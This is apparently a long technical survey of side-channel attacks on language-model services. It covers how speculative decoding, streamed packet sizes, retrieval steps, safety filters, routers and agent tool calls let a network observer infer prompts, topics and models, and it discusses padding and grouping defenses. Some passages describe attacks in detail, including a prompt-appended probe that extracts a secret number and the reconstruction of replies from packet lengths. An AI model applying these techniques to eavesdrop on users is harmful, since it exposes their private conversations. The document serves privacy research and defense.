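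Mistral-7B refused only 2 of 22 forbidden requests and answered the others at full length, so there were almost no refusals to measure. The attack also failed on a common production setup, vLLM with a caching program called LMCache, which writes to main memory in short bursts. On other setups, Song, Cao and colleagues could stop the leak by placing the two customers on separate memory controllers, the circuits through which processors reach main memory.

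### How speculative decoding makes speed depend on the text

The formula for N assumes that each token takes about the same time to generate, which isn't true with speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass. This saves time because checking several tokens together takes hardly longer than generating one. The server keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that the large model rejects, replaces that one and starts a new draft. If the large model accepts the whole draft, the same pass supplies one extra token.

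*Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026) gives the rule for accepting drafted tokens when the server samples replies at random. If the small model gave a drafted token probability q and the large model gives it p, the server accepts it with probability min(1, p/q). It therefore accepts a token with q = 0.8 and p = 0.4 half the time. After a rejection, the server samples a replacement from the tokens that the large model rates as more likely than the small model did, in proportion to the difference. The finished text then follows the large model's probabilities exactly, so drafting affects when tokens arrive but not how likely they are.

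Suppose the small model drafts k tokens and the large model accepts each with probability a, independently of the others. Every pass yields one token from the large model. It yields a first drafted token with probability a, a second with probability a², and so on, because a token counts only if all those before it passed. The expected number of tokens per pass is

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

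With k = 4, and ignoring the time spent drafting, the running example's 300-token reply would take:

| Acceptance rate | Tokens per pass | Passes | Time at 0.02 s per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.36 | 89 | 1.8 s |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 155 | 3.1 s |
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 6.0 s |

Predictable text arrives faster, so an observer who assumes a fixed speed will misjudge its length. Zhang and colleagues suspected that techniques that speed up predictable text contributed to the weak correlation between token count and time in GPT-4o.

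In practice, acceptances are not independent. The large model may accept a whole stock phrase and then reject the next draft at its first token because of a rare name, so the speed varies within each reply. The prompt can strongly affect this variation. Jones and colleagues added text designed to make the two models disagree, and in the worst case the large model needed 3.2 times as many passes per token. They aimed to raise the victim's costs, but the result also shows how much speed can depend on input.

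### Telling topics apart by speed

Carlini and Nasr tested five similar open-source methods on their own server. Users asked for medical advice or help with programming, and the observer had to tell which from the times between packets. After ten messages, the observer was right in 89.5 to 99.8 percent of cases, depending on the method.

Carlini and Nasr then looked for the same effect in commercial models. In June 2023, GPT-4 generated easy text, such as counting to 100, and hard text, such as a program to test for prime numbers, at the same speed. The January 2024 preview of GPT-4 Turbo generated the easy text 10 percent faster than the hard text, and the April 2024 release generated it twice as fast. The researchers could not tell which technique OpenAI had introduced, so the results are evidence that speed depended on content, but not that speculative decoding was the cause.

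The table shows what an observer could tell apart on these services in 2024:

| Service | Task | Success | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50 numbers in order or at random | 94.7% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Opus, times only | the same | 60% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Opus, times and packet sizes | the same | 100% | 50% |
| ChatGPT website, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | medical or programming question | 79% and 82% | 50% |
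| ChatGPT website, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | which of ten languages | 49% and 48% | 10% |

Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens into one packet, which distorted the timing. Carlini and Nasr corrected for this by using each packet's size to count its tokens. The website tests also used both packet sizes and times, but only for the first 400 packets of each reply, so that total length could not reveal the answer. The topic test is narrow, with 40 questions sent 20 times each.

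An attacker's measurements can also go out of date. Over a month, the attack kept working on Claude, gradually weakened on GPT-4 and suddenly became no better than chance on GPT-3.5, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it served that model.

### Recovering a message by asking questions

Carlini and Nasr recovered exact messages only in the laboratory, under conditions that unusually favored the attacker. The attacker could add text to the victim's prompt and time the reply, but could not read the prompt or the reply. A company might be in the attacker's position if its app combines a user's private text with its own template and sends both to another firm's model.

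In one test, the private text was one of 1,000 known questions. The attacker added 100 instructions in turn, such as a request for a brief answer, and timed each reply. Using all the timings together, the attacker identified the question every time.

In another test, the prompt contained a secret number from 1 to 1,000, and the attacker added a yes-or-no question about its first digit. The question had to be worded so awkwardly that the small model always drafted "no", while the large model usually answered correctly. When the answer was "no", the server accepted the draft and the next token came quickly. When it was "yes", the server had to discard the draft, and the next token came late. A plain question revealed the answer 56 percent of the time. After ten rounds of automatic rewording, this rose to 97.2 percent for a large model with 7 billion parameters and 99.3 percent for one with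 70 billion. If every answer were right, finding three digits would take at most 30 questions, whereas guessing the whole number could take 1,000.

### Fingerprints from tokens per packet

If a server sends all the tokens from one pass in a single packet, the packet's size shows roughly how many drafted tokens the large model accepted. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used the sequence of these counts to identify the question a user had asked. They imagined a medical chatbot that answers 50 known questions about diseases. The attacker recorded up to 30 replies to each question, then tried to match new replies to the questions. Random guessing would be right 2 percent of the time.

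| Method | Where its drafts come from | Success at temperature 0.3 | Success at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | a store of past conversations | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | a small model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | phrases the model generated earlier | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | the large model's own internal values | 77.6% | 24% |

A higher temperature makes replies more varied, which blurs the fingerprint. The EAGLE results come from a vLLM server that the researchers ran in a cloud data center, more than 1,500 miles from the client. The researchers tested the other three locally, and none of the tests involved a commercial chatbot.

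The attack was much weaker when users phrased the same questions in their own words. The highest success rates for the three local methods then ranged from 19 to 40 percent. When the attacker had trained on a separate list of common diseases, 23 to 36 percent of guesses named a disease with symptoms similar to the correct one, compared with 6 percent for random picks from that list.

Timing was a poor substitute for packet size. On the vLLM server, Wei and colleagues identified only 14.4 percent of questions from arrival times, and 6.4 percent when they simulated a heavy load. This is compatible with the high scores on commercial models, because there the observer had to choose between two prompts instead of fifty. The results suggest that on a busy service, timing alone is better for telling apart a few very different possibilities than for picking one question from a long list.

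REST also exposed the conversations in its store to an ordinary customer. REST drafts tokens only by looking up how stored text continues, so tokens that arrive together must have come from the store. The researchers asked for ordinary paragraphs, noted which tokens arrived in groups, and asked the model to extend those phrases. In three hours they collected about 200,000 distinct sequences from a store of 120,000 conversations. If a company filled such a store with its users' chats, one customer could read fragments of what others had written. The company could prevent this by storing only public text.

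### Hiding the rhythm

Carlini and Nasr proposed that the server release one token at fixed intervals and send an empty message when none is ready. Using GPT-4o's measured delays, they calculated that an interval of 10 milliseconds would add almost no delay but increase traffic by 50 to 300 percent. At 80 milliseconds, traffic would grow by less than 10 percent and each token would arrive 4 to 13 milliseconds later. The interval has to suit the server, since the model in the running example writes a token every 20 milliseconds and would take four times as long with an 80-millisecond interval.

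Wei and colleagues tested ways to hide the number of tokens in each packet, including grouping the output of several passes before sending it and padding packets with extra bytes. The table gives the attack's success at a temperature of 0.8. The grouping column shows the lowest figures they reached.

| Method | No defense | Output of 20 passes grouped | Up to 48 random bytes added | All packets padded to 1,024 bytes |
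|---|---|---|---|---|
| LADE | 65.6% | 9.2% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| BiLD | 49.2% | 11.2% | 4.8% | 2% |
| REST | 100% | 52% | 27.2% | 2% |

Grouping adds no data, but at 0.02 seconds per pass the user would see new text only every 0.4 seconds. Random padding multiplied the amount of text data by 5 to 8, and fixed padding multiplied it by 230. Those factors overstate how much a whole packet grows because they exclude the formatting around each token, about 150 bytes on Claude 3.

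An operator can also turn speculative decoding off. Every pass then produces one token regardless of the text, and the quality of the replies stays the same, but the operator loses the speed-up, which Wei and colleagues put at a factor of two to five. Few operators are likely to give that up. Jones and colleagues report that widely used serving programs support the technique, and *NetEcho* (2025) notes that DeepSeek already uses a similar one, multi-token prediction, in its commercial service. The attacks on commercial models described here all date from 2024, so they don't show how much today's versions leak.

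### Hiding the length

Variable length cannot be switched off in this way. A model ends its reply by producing a special token, and when it does so depends on the content of the reply. Releasing tokens at fixed intervals makes them easier to count, because the observer no longer has to estimate the time per token.

The server can pad every reply to the longest expected length. For translation, Zhang and colleagues estimated that delaying the faster replies would raise the average response time by 93 percent on Tower, where Korean needs about twice as many tokens as other languages, and by about 13 percent on the other two models. Hiding the byte counts as well would require 67 percent more data on Tower and 108 percent more on the others.

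Padding every reply to the length of the longest would cause much longer delays in open-ended chat. If the longest reply had 2,000 tokens, the running example's 300-token reply would take 40 seconds instead of 6. A streaming service could show the real text immediately and follow it with dummy packets, so the user would not have to wait. But a user who sent the next message before the dummy packets ended would reveal that the real reply had been shorter.

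Asking the model for a fixed length adds less overhead but is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues changed "Provide an explanation" to "Provide a 60-word explanation" in three tasks that had severe leaks. The attack's precision fell from 88.2 to 61.9 percent on GPT-4o but rose from 79.3 to 80.3 percent on Gemma2-9B.

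## What encrypted streaming traffic reveals

A network observer can learn more from a streamed reply than how long it took to write, because encryption leaves the size of every packet visible. Chat services protect their traffic with TLS, the standard encryption protocol of the web, which also leaves each packet's direction and the server's address visible. The ciphers that TLS commonly uses add a fixed number of bytes to whatever they encrypt:

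encrypted size = original size + constant

If a server sends each token in its own packet, the packet's size therefore reveals how many characters the token has.

### From packet sizes to words

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, turned this into an attack that reconstructs replies. Tokenizers usually attach a space to the word after it, so "I need more details about your rash." becomes eight tokens. The sizes below assume 100 bytes of formatting in every packet, a figure chosen for illustration:

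| Token | I | need | more | details | about | your | rash | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, including the space | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Packet size, one token per packet | 101 | 105 | 105 | 108 | 106 | 105 | 105 | 101 |
| Packet size, whole reply sent again each time | 101 | 106 | 111 | 119 | 125 | 130 | 135 | 136 |

At the time, ChatGPT's website worked as shown in the last row, so the observer had to subtract each size from the next to get the token lengths.

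Many sentences share the same sequence of lengths. If the missing words in "She has a … and a …" are nouns of four and five letters, there are at least 880 choices for the first and 905 for the second, or almost 800,000 combinations. Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess likely English text from the lengths. They split each reply into rough sentences at the one-character tokens, which are nearly always punctuation. One copy of the model guessed the opening sentence, and another guessed each later sentence using the previous guess as context.

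On the opening sentences of 10,000 GPT-4 replies, the attack got the topic right for 55 percent and came very close to the wording for 29 percent. Opening sentences are often stock phrases. For whole replies, the figures fall to 38 and 5.5 percent, and only 0.3 percent came out exactly right. A version trained on general text instead of GPT-4's replies succeeded on only 5 percent of opening sentences.

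The test for getting the topic right was also lenient, requiring a similarity above 0.5 between the embeddings of the guess and the original. One guess that passed was about how alcohol can harm "sleep patterns", while the original sentence was about "liver function". An eavesdropper would have learned that the conversation was about alcohol and health but been wrong about the user's concern.

Weiss and colleagues then ran the attack on live traffic from OpenAI and Microsoft. It identified the topic of 30 to 53 percent of opening sentences on the websites and 18 percent on OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. Of the 16 services they examined, 11 were vulnerable, three possibly were, and two (Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot) were not.

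This attack relies mostly on packet sizes rather than timing. That affects the choice of defense, because extra bytes can disguise a packet's size without changing when it arrives. In March 2024, Cloudflare, which hosts models for other companies, responded by adding text of random length to each streamed token. By late 2025, according to *NetEcho*, the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites were all grouping tokens and padding packets.

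### Whisper Leak

An observer can learn what a conversation is about without reconstructing any of its text. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested the streaming APIs of 28 models to see whether traffic alone could show that a user had asked about one chosen subject, the legality of money laundering.

The researchers wrote 100 versions of the question with the help of a language model and sent each version 100 times. As background, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They inserted extra spaces at random so that no two prompts were identical, which kept provider caches from affecting the times. For each reply, they recorded the sequence of packet sizes and the gaps between packets.

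Three kinds of classifier then learned to separate the two groups. The first, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees. The second, an LSTM, is a neural network that reads a sequence step by step. The third was a small version of the language model BERT, adapted to read sizes and gaps as if they were words. McDonald and Bar Or held back 20 of the 100 phrasings for testing and repeated the experiment five times with different splits.

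A classifier gives every conversation a score, and the observer flags those above a cut-off. Recall is the share of conversations about the target topic that the observer flags, and precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about that topic. Lowering the cut-off raises recall but usually brings more false alarms. The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 100 percent, while random guessing gives about 50 percent on this data because nearly half the conversations were about money laundering.

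The best classifier for each model scored above 98 percent for 12 of the 28 models and above 97 percent for 17. (The paper's text gives 17 above 98 percent, which doesn't match its table.) The lowest score was 71 percent, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

### How much of the leak is timing

McDonald and Bar Or also trained each classifier on sizes alone and on times alone. The table gives the best AUPRC from the three classifiers for six of the models, along with an estimate of how many tokens the service put in each packet:

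| Model | Tokens per packet | Sizes only | Times only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Turbo (Alibaba) | 4.4 | 98.9% | 71.9% | 99.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 6.0 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 17.7 | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 2.2 | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

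Most of the leak came from packet sizes. On the 17 most exposed models, adding packet timing to the sizes never raised the best score by more than 0.3 points. Timing alone still beat guessing on every model, with scores from 58 to 85 percent and a median of 72.

Timing matters more when the service sends many tokens together. The size of a large group reveals little about any one word, but the wait for it still depends on how long the server took to produce it. Timing alone worked better than packet size alone on all three Gemini models and on one of Microsoft's. On Claude 3 Haiku, each scored about 80 percent alone and the two together scored 91, so they must have carried partly different information. The balance also depends on the task. When Pouryousef and colleagues sorted replies from self-hosted models by which of six kinds of prompt had produced them, timing alone was right 55 percent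 of the time and packet size alone 49 percent.

### One conversation in 10,000

In McDonald and Bar Or's data, nearly every second conversation was on the target topic. An internet provider looking for a rare topic would face very different odds. Suppose it watches a million conversations, of which 100 (one in 10,000) are on target, and its classifier catches 20 of them. The value of an alarm then depends on the false-positive rate, the share of innocent conversations that the classifier flags by mistake:

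| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 17% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 67% |

A classifier that is wrong about only one innocent conversation in a thousand would still produce 50 false alarms for every real find.

McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to these odds. For 17 of the 28 models, they report 100 percent precision at 20 percent recall, which means no false alarms. Microsoft, where both work, concluded from this that a government or internet provider could reliably identify users who ask about particular sensitive subjects.

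The test was too small to support such a strong conclusion. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected precision falls from 100 percent at 20 percent recall to 10.5 percent at 50 percent recall. A single false alarm among about 2,340 background conversations would produce exactly that drop. That number is a fifth of the background set, the same share that McDonald and Bar Or held back from the target questions. Even if a classifier raises no false alarms on 2,340 conversations, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.13 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate and 20 percent recall, only about 1.5 percent of alarms would be right. McDonald and Bar Or warn that the projections go well beyond their test data.

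The classifiers were also tested on something narrower than a topic. The 20 phrasings in each test were versions of much the same question as the 80 used for training, so the classifiers may have learned to recognize one kind of answer. Microsoft lists protests, elections and banned material among the subjects a government might look for, but the experiment tested none of them. The background questions included few on closely related subjects, such as tax evasion, and those questions would be the most likely to cause false alarms.

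An observer can improve a classifier by collecting more data. McDonald and Bar Or collected 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service, and their classification scores kept rising as they trained on more of them. An observer can also wait until the classifier has flagged the same person several times. The danger is therefore greatest for someone who returns often to a subject on a network that a patient adversary controls.

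### Recovering whole conversations

*NetEcho* describes an attack that tries to recover both the prompt and the reply from services that already have some defenses. The attacker must know which application the victim uses and have ordinary customer access to it. Before the attack, the attacker sends the application 5,000 to 10,000 prompts like those they expect from the victim and records the text and traffic of each exchange.

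The attacker first finds the recorded exchanges whose traffic looks most like the victim's. Using these as examples, a language model on the attacker's machine generates a likely reply, choosing only tokens that fit the observed lengths. A second model predicts the prompt. The attacker sends the predicted prompt to the real application, compares the resulting traffic with the victim's, and adds the new exchange to the collection. The experiments allowed three rounds of this process.

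The study used medical prompts, which asked which disease on a list best matched some symptoms, and prompts built on clauses from legal contracts. Each set had ten topics, so guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. The table shows how often a classifier identified the topic, first from the number of tokens that arrived together and then with the token lengths added:

| Service | Medical: grouping only | Medical: with lengths | Legal: grouping only | Legal: with lengths |
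|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek website | 73% | 98% | 55% | 93% |
| DeepSeek API | 73% | 94% | 54% | 89% |
| GPT-4o API | 11% | 73% | 10% | 81% |
| Website built on a GPT model | 11% | 92% | 11% | 89% |
| Website built on vLLM, padded API | 78% | 92% | 65% | 90% |
| vLLM API | 77% | 87% | 61% | 86% |

The grouping of tokens in the traffic carried information on the DeepSeek and vLLM services because they generate more tokens at once when the text is predictable. It carried no useful information on the GPT services.

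The two websites in the fourth and fifth rows show why a provider's defense may not protect the user. The provider groups or pads the tokens it sends to the company running the website. The company's software unpacks them and sends the user a new stream, with one unpadded token per packet. Someone on the user's wireless network sees only this second stream. *NetEcho* found that popular software for building chat websites had no option to pad it.

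The claim that an attacker can recover whole conversations calls for more caution. *NetEcho* reports success on 95 percent of victims, but it counts any recovery with an average similarity above 50 percent as a success. The attack starts by retrieving examples from the attacker's own exchanges, and these already score near or above that threshold. Their six reported similarity scores average 69 percent on the medical set and 52 percent on the legal set. The medical prompts were so uniform that the retrieved ones already had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the victim's prompts, and the full attack changed this by no more than 0.02.

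The legal set provides better evidence because its scores rose well above the starting point. On DeepSeek's website, the character-level similarity of the replies rose from 0.42 for the retrieved examples to 0.90 for the recovered text. On the GPT-4o API, which obscures the lengths, it reached only 0.49. Similarity for the prompts, which contain the user's own words, rose from 0.31 to between 0.44 and 0.47. An eavesdropper can therefore recover much of a formulaic reply, but considerably less of what the user wrote.

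Attacking 1,200 conversations took about $55 in API fees and 150 hours of GPU time across all the experiments. A larger test with 100 legal topics, some more common than others, needed 80,000 recorded exchanges and cost $1,000. In that test, the topic classifier was right 92 percent of the time on the website and 80 percent on the API.

### Recognizing a model by its rhythm

Attacks like these work best when the observer knows which model is in use, because they need training traffic from the same service. The gaps between tokens can help identify the model. In *LLMs Have Rhythm* (2025), Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues ran 16 small open models on one GPU and found average gaps from 2.9 milliseconds for the smallest Llama model to 9.9 milliseconds for the larger of two Gemma2 models. Individual gaps typically varied by about a millisecond or less, so the averages alone separated many of the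 models. The gaps also depend on the hardware. On a CPU, the same models had average gaps of 20 to 140 milliseconds.

Sending traffic over the internet badly distorts the gaps between packets. When a client in Sweden used small language models on a server in Qatar, the average gap grew to between 57 and 176 milliseconds, and the variation was larger than the average. A neural network trained on the raw gaps and packet sizes memorized its training data and failed on new traffic. Alhazbi and colleagues then computed 36 summary measures for short stretches of traffic, such as burstiness and the regularity of the gaps. Using these measures, the neural network recognized most of the models with precision and recall above 85 percent, although it often confused members of the Phi family with one another.

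They also trained a network on ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. It still recognized most of them on a different day and from a different country, and it mainly confused models from the same company. Some of the 36 measures include packet sizes, so these results don't isolate the effect of timing. Pouryousef and colleagues tested timing and packet size separately on ten self-hosted models, and identified the model 67 percent of the time from timing and 88 percent from packet size.

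Alhazbi and colleagues suggest that customers could also use the same method to check whether a provider is running the model it charges for.

### Padding, grouping and fake packets

McDonald and Bar Or measured three defenses on GPT-4o mini, one of the models that was hardest to protect. They tested random padding on live traffic from Azure and simulated the other two on recorded traffic from OpenAI:

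| Defense | AUPRC before | AUPRC after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding of each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data per packet |
| Tokens sent in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The server in the running example writes a token every 0.02 seconds, so groups of five would arrive every 0.1 seconds, a delay few readers would mind.

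Microsoft considers the padded service no longer a practical risk, despite the score of 92.9 percent. That judgment is easier to understand if only one conversation in 10,000 is a target. In the main test, the same model on Azure had an AUPRC of 93.4 percent without padding. At those odds, the projected precision was 100 percent at 5 percent recall but only 2.3 percent at 10 percent recall, so if an observer tried to catch even a tenth of the target conversations, nearly 98 percent of the flagged conversations would be false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or did not publish the same projection for padded traffic, so outsiders can't check Microsoft's claim directly.

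Grouping tokens worked much better on most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or simulated, where sending five at a time removed most of the risk. But in real traffic, the attack still scored 99 percent against Alibaba's models, which already sent about 4.4 tokens per packet. McDonald and Bar Or suspect that providers group tokens to reduce the number of packets or screen updates, not to protect users.

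Padding does not hide timing, and how much that matters depends on the service. In *NetEcho*'s simulations with padding, an observer could use only the way tokens were grouped. For GPT-4o, the observer's accuracy was 10 or 11 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. For DeepSeek's website, the observer would still identify the topic of 73 percent of medical conversations and 55 percent of legal ones. A provider that writes several tokens at once therefore needs to hide their timing as well as their size.

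Fake packets help only in large numbers. When *NetEcho* inserted copies of real packets at random positions, 20 percent extra traffic left topic accuracy above 75 percent in five of six tests. Doubling the traffic lowered accuracy to between 12 and 39 percent. In McDonald and Bar Or's tests on eight models, fake packets also did little to hide timing. The AUPRC from timing alone was 64 to 84 percent without them and 61 to 82 percent with them.

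### Which providers have acted

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and published in November, after several had responded. They had collected their scores for the 28 models before those providers deployed fixes. The table also includes Cloudflare's earlier response to Weiss and colleagues:

| Provider | Defense in place | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | March 2024 | Text of random length with each token |
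| OpenAI | August 2025 | A field called "obfuscation" with random text |
| xAI | August 2025 | Not described |
| Mistral | September 2025 | A field called "p" with a similar effect |
| Microsoft Azure | October 2025 | The same kind of field as OpenAI's |

Other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied. McDonald and Bar Or do not name any of these providers. *NetEcho*, from about the same time, lists Cloudflare as the only company that claimed to pad its API traffic, which conflicts with the dates given for OpenAI's change. The traffic *NetEcho* studied may predate that change. If so, its results for the GPT-4o API would also be out of date.

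iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used Whisper Leak against real users. That is weak comfort, since an observer who only records passing traffic leaves no trace on the user's computer or the provider's servers.

As of late 2026, it is unclear how well these fixes protect commercial services. Apart from Microsoft's own check of Azure, none of the studies cited here has measured a commercial service since it added padding. The 2026 benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues used models on the researchers' own server, so it shows that unprotected streaming still leaks information but doesn't test the deployed defenses. Websites that repackage a provider's stream may have no protection.

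Microsoft suggests that users avoid very sensitive subjects on untrusted networks, use a VPN (which adds a second layer of encryption and sends traffic through another company's servers), or turn streaming off where the service allows it. A VPN hides the destination from someone on the same wireless network, but the VPN company and the networks beyond it can then observe the traffic to the service. A VPN doesn't necessarily remove the traffic pattern either, and Alhazbi and colleagues describe their method as robust to changes of network, including a VPN. Turning streaming off hides the sequence of packets, but an observer still sees the total size of the reply and the time it took.

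### The user's pause as a signal

The observer can also measure the user delay, because packet directions show when a reply ends and when the next message leaves. This delay includes the time the user spends reading, thinking and typing, so it might reveal something about the reply or the user.

In the running example, the 300-token reply is roughly 225 words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs about 56 seconds to read it. The text arrives in only 6 seconds, so about 50 seconds of reading remain after the last packet. A reply twice as long would leave about 100 seconds. An observer could therefore use the pause to estimate the reply's length, but on an ordinary streaming service they can estimate it far more accurately from the packets.

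The pause before the user's next message would be more useful to an eavesdropper if the provider hid the reply's length, for example by following every short reply with dummy packets. The pause might also carry information that the packets don't, since a user might skim an answer about something familiar and read a worrying medical answer twice. The signal would be noisy, because a long pause can equally mean that the user was writing a long message or was away. The size of the next message would help identify when the user was writing, because it shows roughly how much they typed or pasted.

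None of the studies cited here tests whether the user delay reveals anything about a conversation. McDonald and Bar Or expect conversations with several turns to leak more than single questions, but they did not test any. Their prompts came from scripts, so nobody was reading the replies. In a proper test, people would read replies of equal length on different subjects, and researchers would record how long they took to respond. The researchers would then have to check whether adding these delays improves a classifier that already has the packet sizes and times.

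If the pause before a user's next message does leak, padding the replies won't hide it, because the pause depends on when the user's device sends that message. The application on the device would have to delay messages or send fake ones, much as OpenSSH now does with keystrokes.

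## What changes when several steps or agents are chained

Besides calling a model, many applications search documents, run tools, check text for safety or choose between models. They often run these steps only when the text requires them, so the delay depends on which steps ran as well as on the length of the reply.

Suppose a company's assistant answers general questions directly but searches the personnel files when a question mentions an employee, and the search takes 0.8 seconds. A network observer who sees the reply start 0.8 seconds late can infer that the question was about an employee. If the ordinary wait follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, the observer's advantage from one question is 0.68. With a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, it is 0.95.

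A second optional step that takes 2 seconds would make the possible extra delays 0, 0.8, 2 and 2.8 seconds, so the total would reveal whether each step ran. With k optional steps there are up to 2ᵏ different paths, but each step adds noise, and paths with similar total times are hard to tell apart. The semantic cache that Song and colleagues attacked is another such branch.

### Document lookups

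Real lookups can take much less or much more than 0.8 seconds. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026), searching about 1,400 stored facts on an Apple M2 computer took a median of 18 milliseconds. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), 95 percent of lookups in 50,000 documents finished in under 0.3 seconds with the fastest of three setups, about 7 seconds with the standard one and about 18 seconds with the slowest.

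A lookup also slows the model down, because the retrieved passages make the prompt longer. *Towards Understanding Systems Trade-offs in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Model Inference* (2024) divides the extra wait for the first token into encoding the question, searching, and prefilling the retrieved text. *How to Discover Knowledge for FutureG* (2026) timed only the model, not the search, and all three models tested still replied fastest without retrieval. In *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (2025), using seven passages instead of three raised the average response time from 10.58 to 10.98 seconds.

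A company that runs the search for every question and discards the results it doesn't need would therefore also have to make the prompts equally long to fully hide the branch. The searches alone would add a noticeable delay. If one question in five needs a search, running it every time raises the average extra wait from 0.16 to 0.8 seconds.

*The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) compared response times with retrieval and with the full documents in the prompt. The medians were 3.63 and 4.00 seconds for two kinds of retrieval and 2.82 seconds without, a difference that might help an observer tell whether a system uses retrieval. The averages seem to suggest a weak signal, since they did not differ significantly (5.09 and 5.40 seconds with retrieval, 4.69 without), but a few replies took close to a minute, which makes averages a poor guide to what an observer could learn.

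These studies show that lookups can change response times, but none tested whether, or how reliably, an outsider could detect a lookup from the delay.

### Safety filters

A service can check the user's prompt before the model runs, the reply afterward, or both. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) writes the total time as

total time = prompt filter + model + response filter + 2 × network time

and cites filter times from 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) measured an average of 0.26 seconds for a moderation service and 0.97 seconds for GPT-4o acting as a filter.

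A filter that takes equally long on every message reveals little. What the service does after flagging something could reveal much more. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) describes one design in which a flagged prompt never reaches the model and the user gets a standard refusal. In another, a flagged reply goes through one rewrite and a second check. The table applies both designs to the running example, with a 0.26-second filter and a rewrite that takes as long as the original reply:

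| Design | Reply complete if nothing is flagged | Reply complete after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the prompt | 6.64 s | 0.26 s |
| Filter on the reply, with one rewrite | 6.64 s | 13.28 s |

These times are calculated, not measured. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* timed the filters and the rewriting under different conditions and does not estimate the full delay a user would see. No one seems to have published a measurement of how well an outsider can detect a flagged message by timing a service with such filters. The closest evidence is the experiment in which Song, Cao and colleagues recognized some models' refusals by how long they took.

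Newer filters can check the text while the model is still writing. Those in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less than the 20 milliseconds per token in the running example. Harmless replies would then arrive with almost no added delay, but a reply the filter stopped would still end early.

### Model routers

A router sends each request to a cheaper or a stronger model, depending on the request's content. Different models generate text at different speeds, so timing might reveal which one the router chose. In *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, Chen (2026) used 1.7 million real chat requests to measure what the router's choices reveal to someone who reads a company's logs or bills.

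Chen compared requests of the same length, so length could not explain differences in routing. When RouteLLM, an open-source router, sent half of all requests to the stronger model, it sent harassment and self-harm requests there 19 percentage points less often than comparable ones. It sent medical requests there 31 points less often and sexual requests 10 points more often.

A single routing decision reveals little about a user, but an observer can learn more by combining many. Chen tried to tell people who often asked medical questions from people who never did by counting how many of each person's first 20 requests went to the stronger model. Given one random person from each group, this count put them in the right order 71 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent using message length alone and 50 percent by chance. A router that sorts requests by subject raised this to 92 percent,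 which Chen treats as an upper estimate. The medical results are tentative because the labels, which came from language models, failed Chen's accuracy check.

Using the same model for a whole conversation hardly helped. Adjusting the router to send medical requests to the stronger model as often as other requests of the same length worked better, but this method needs accurate labels. With a classifier that used little compute, about half of the difference remained.

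A network observer would first have to work out which model had replied. Pouryousef and colleagues showed that this is possible in the laboratory. But Chen did not test a network observer, and no one seems to have published a measurement of topics leaking through a router's timing.

### Recognizing agents by their traffic

An agent's tool calls cause pauses in its traffic that an ordinary chat reply doesn't have. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded the encrypted traffic of 50 popular GPTs, versions of ChatGPT customized with their own instructions, files and tools. A slow diagram service caused a long pause, a literature search caused a short one, and image generation caused a pause followed by a large burst of data.

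The researchers prepared 150 prompts for each GPT and had an automated browser send them, which gave 7,311 usable traffic recordings. Their system, AgentPrint, divides each recording into 1,800 time slices and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction. A neural network identified the right GPT from these counts 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for guessing. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.87. The score fell to 0.82 when the observer saw only the traffic with ChatGPT, not the traffic with other sites the browser contacted.

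AgentPrint also distinguished five kinds of activity, such as generating an image or calling an outside service. The F1 score for this is 0.92 in the paper's main text and 0.89 in its appendix.

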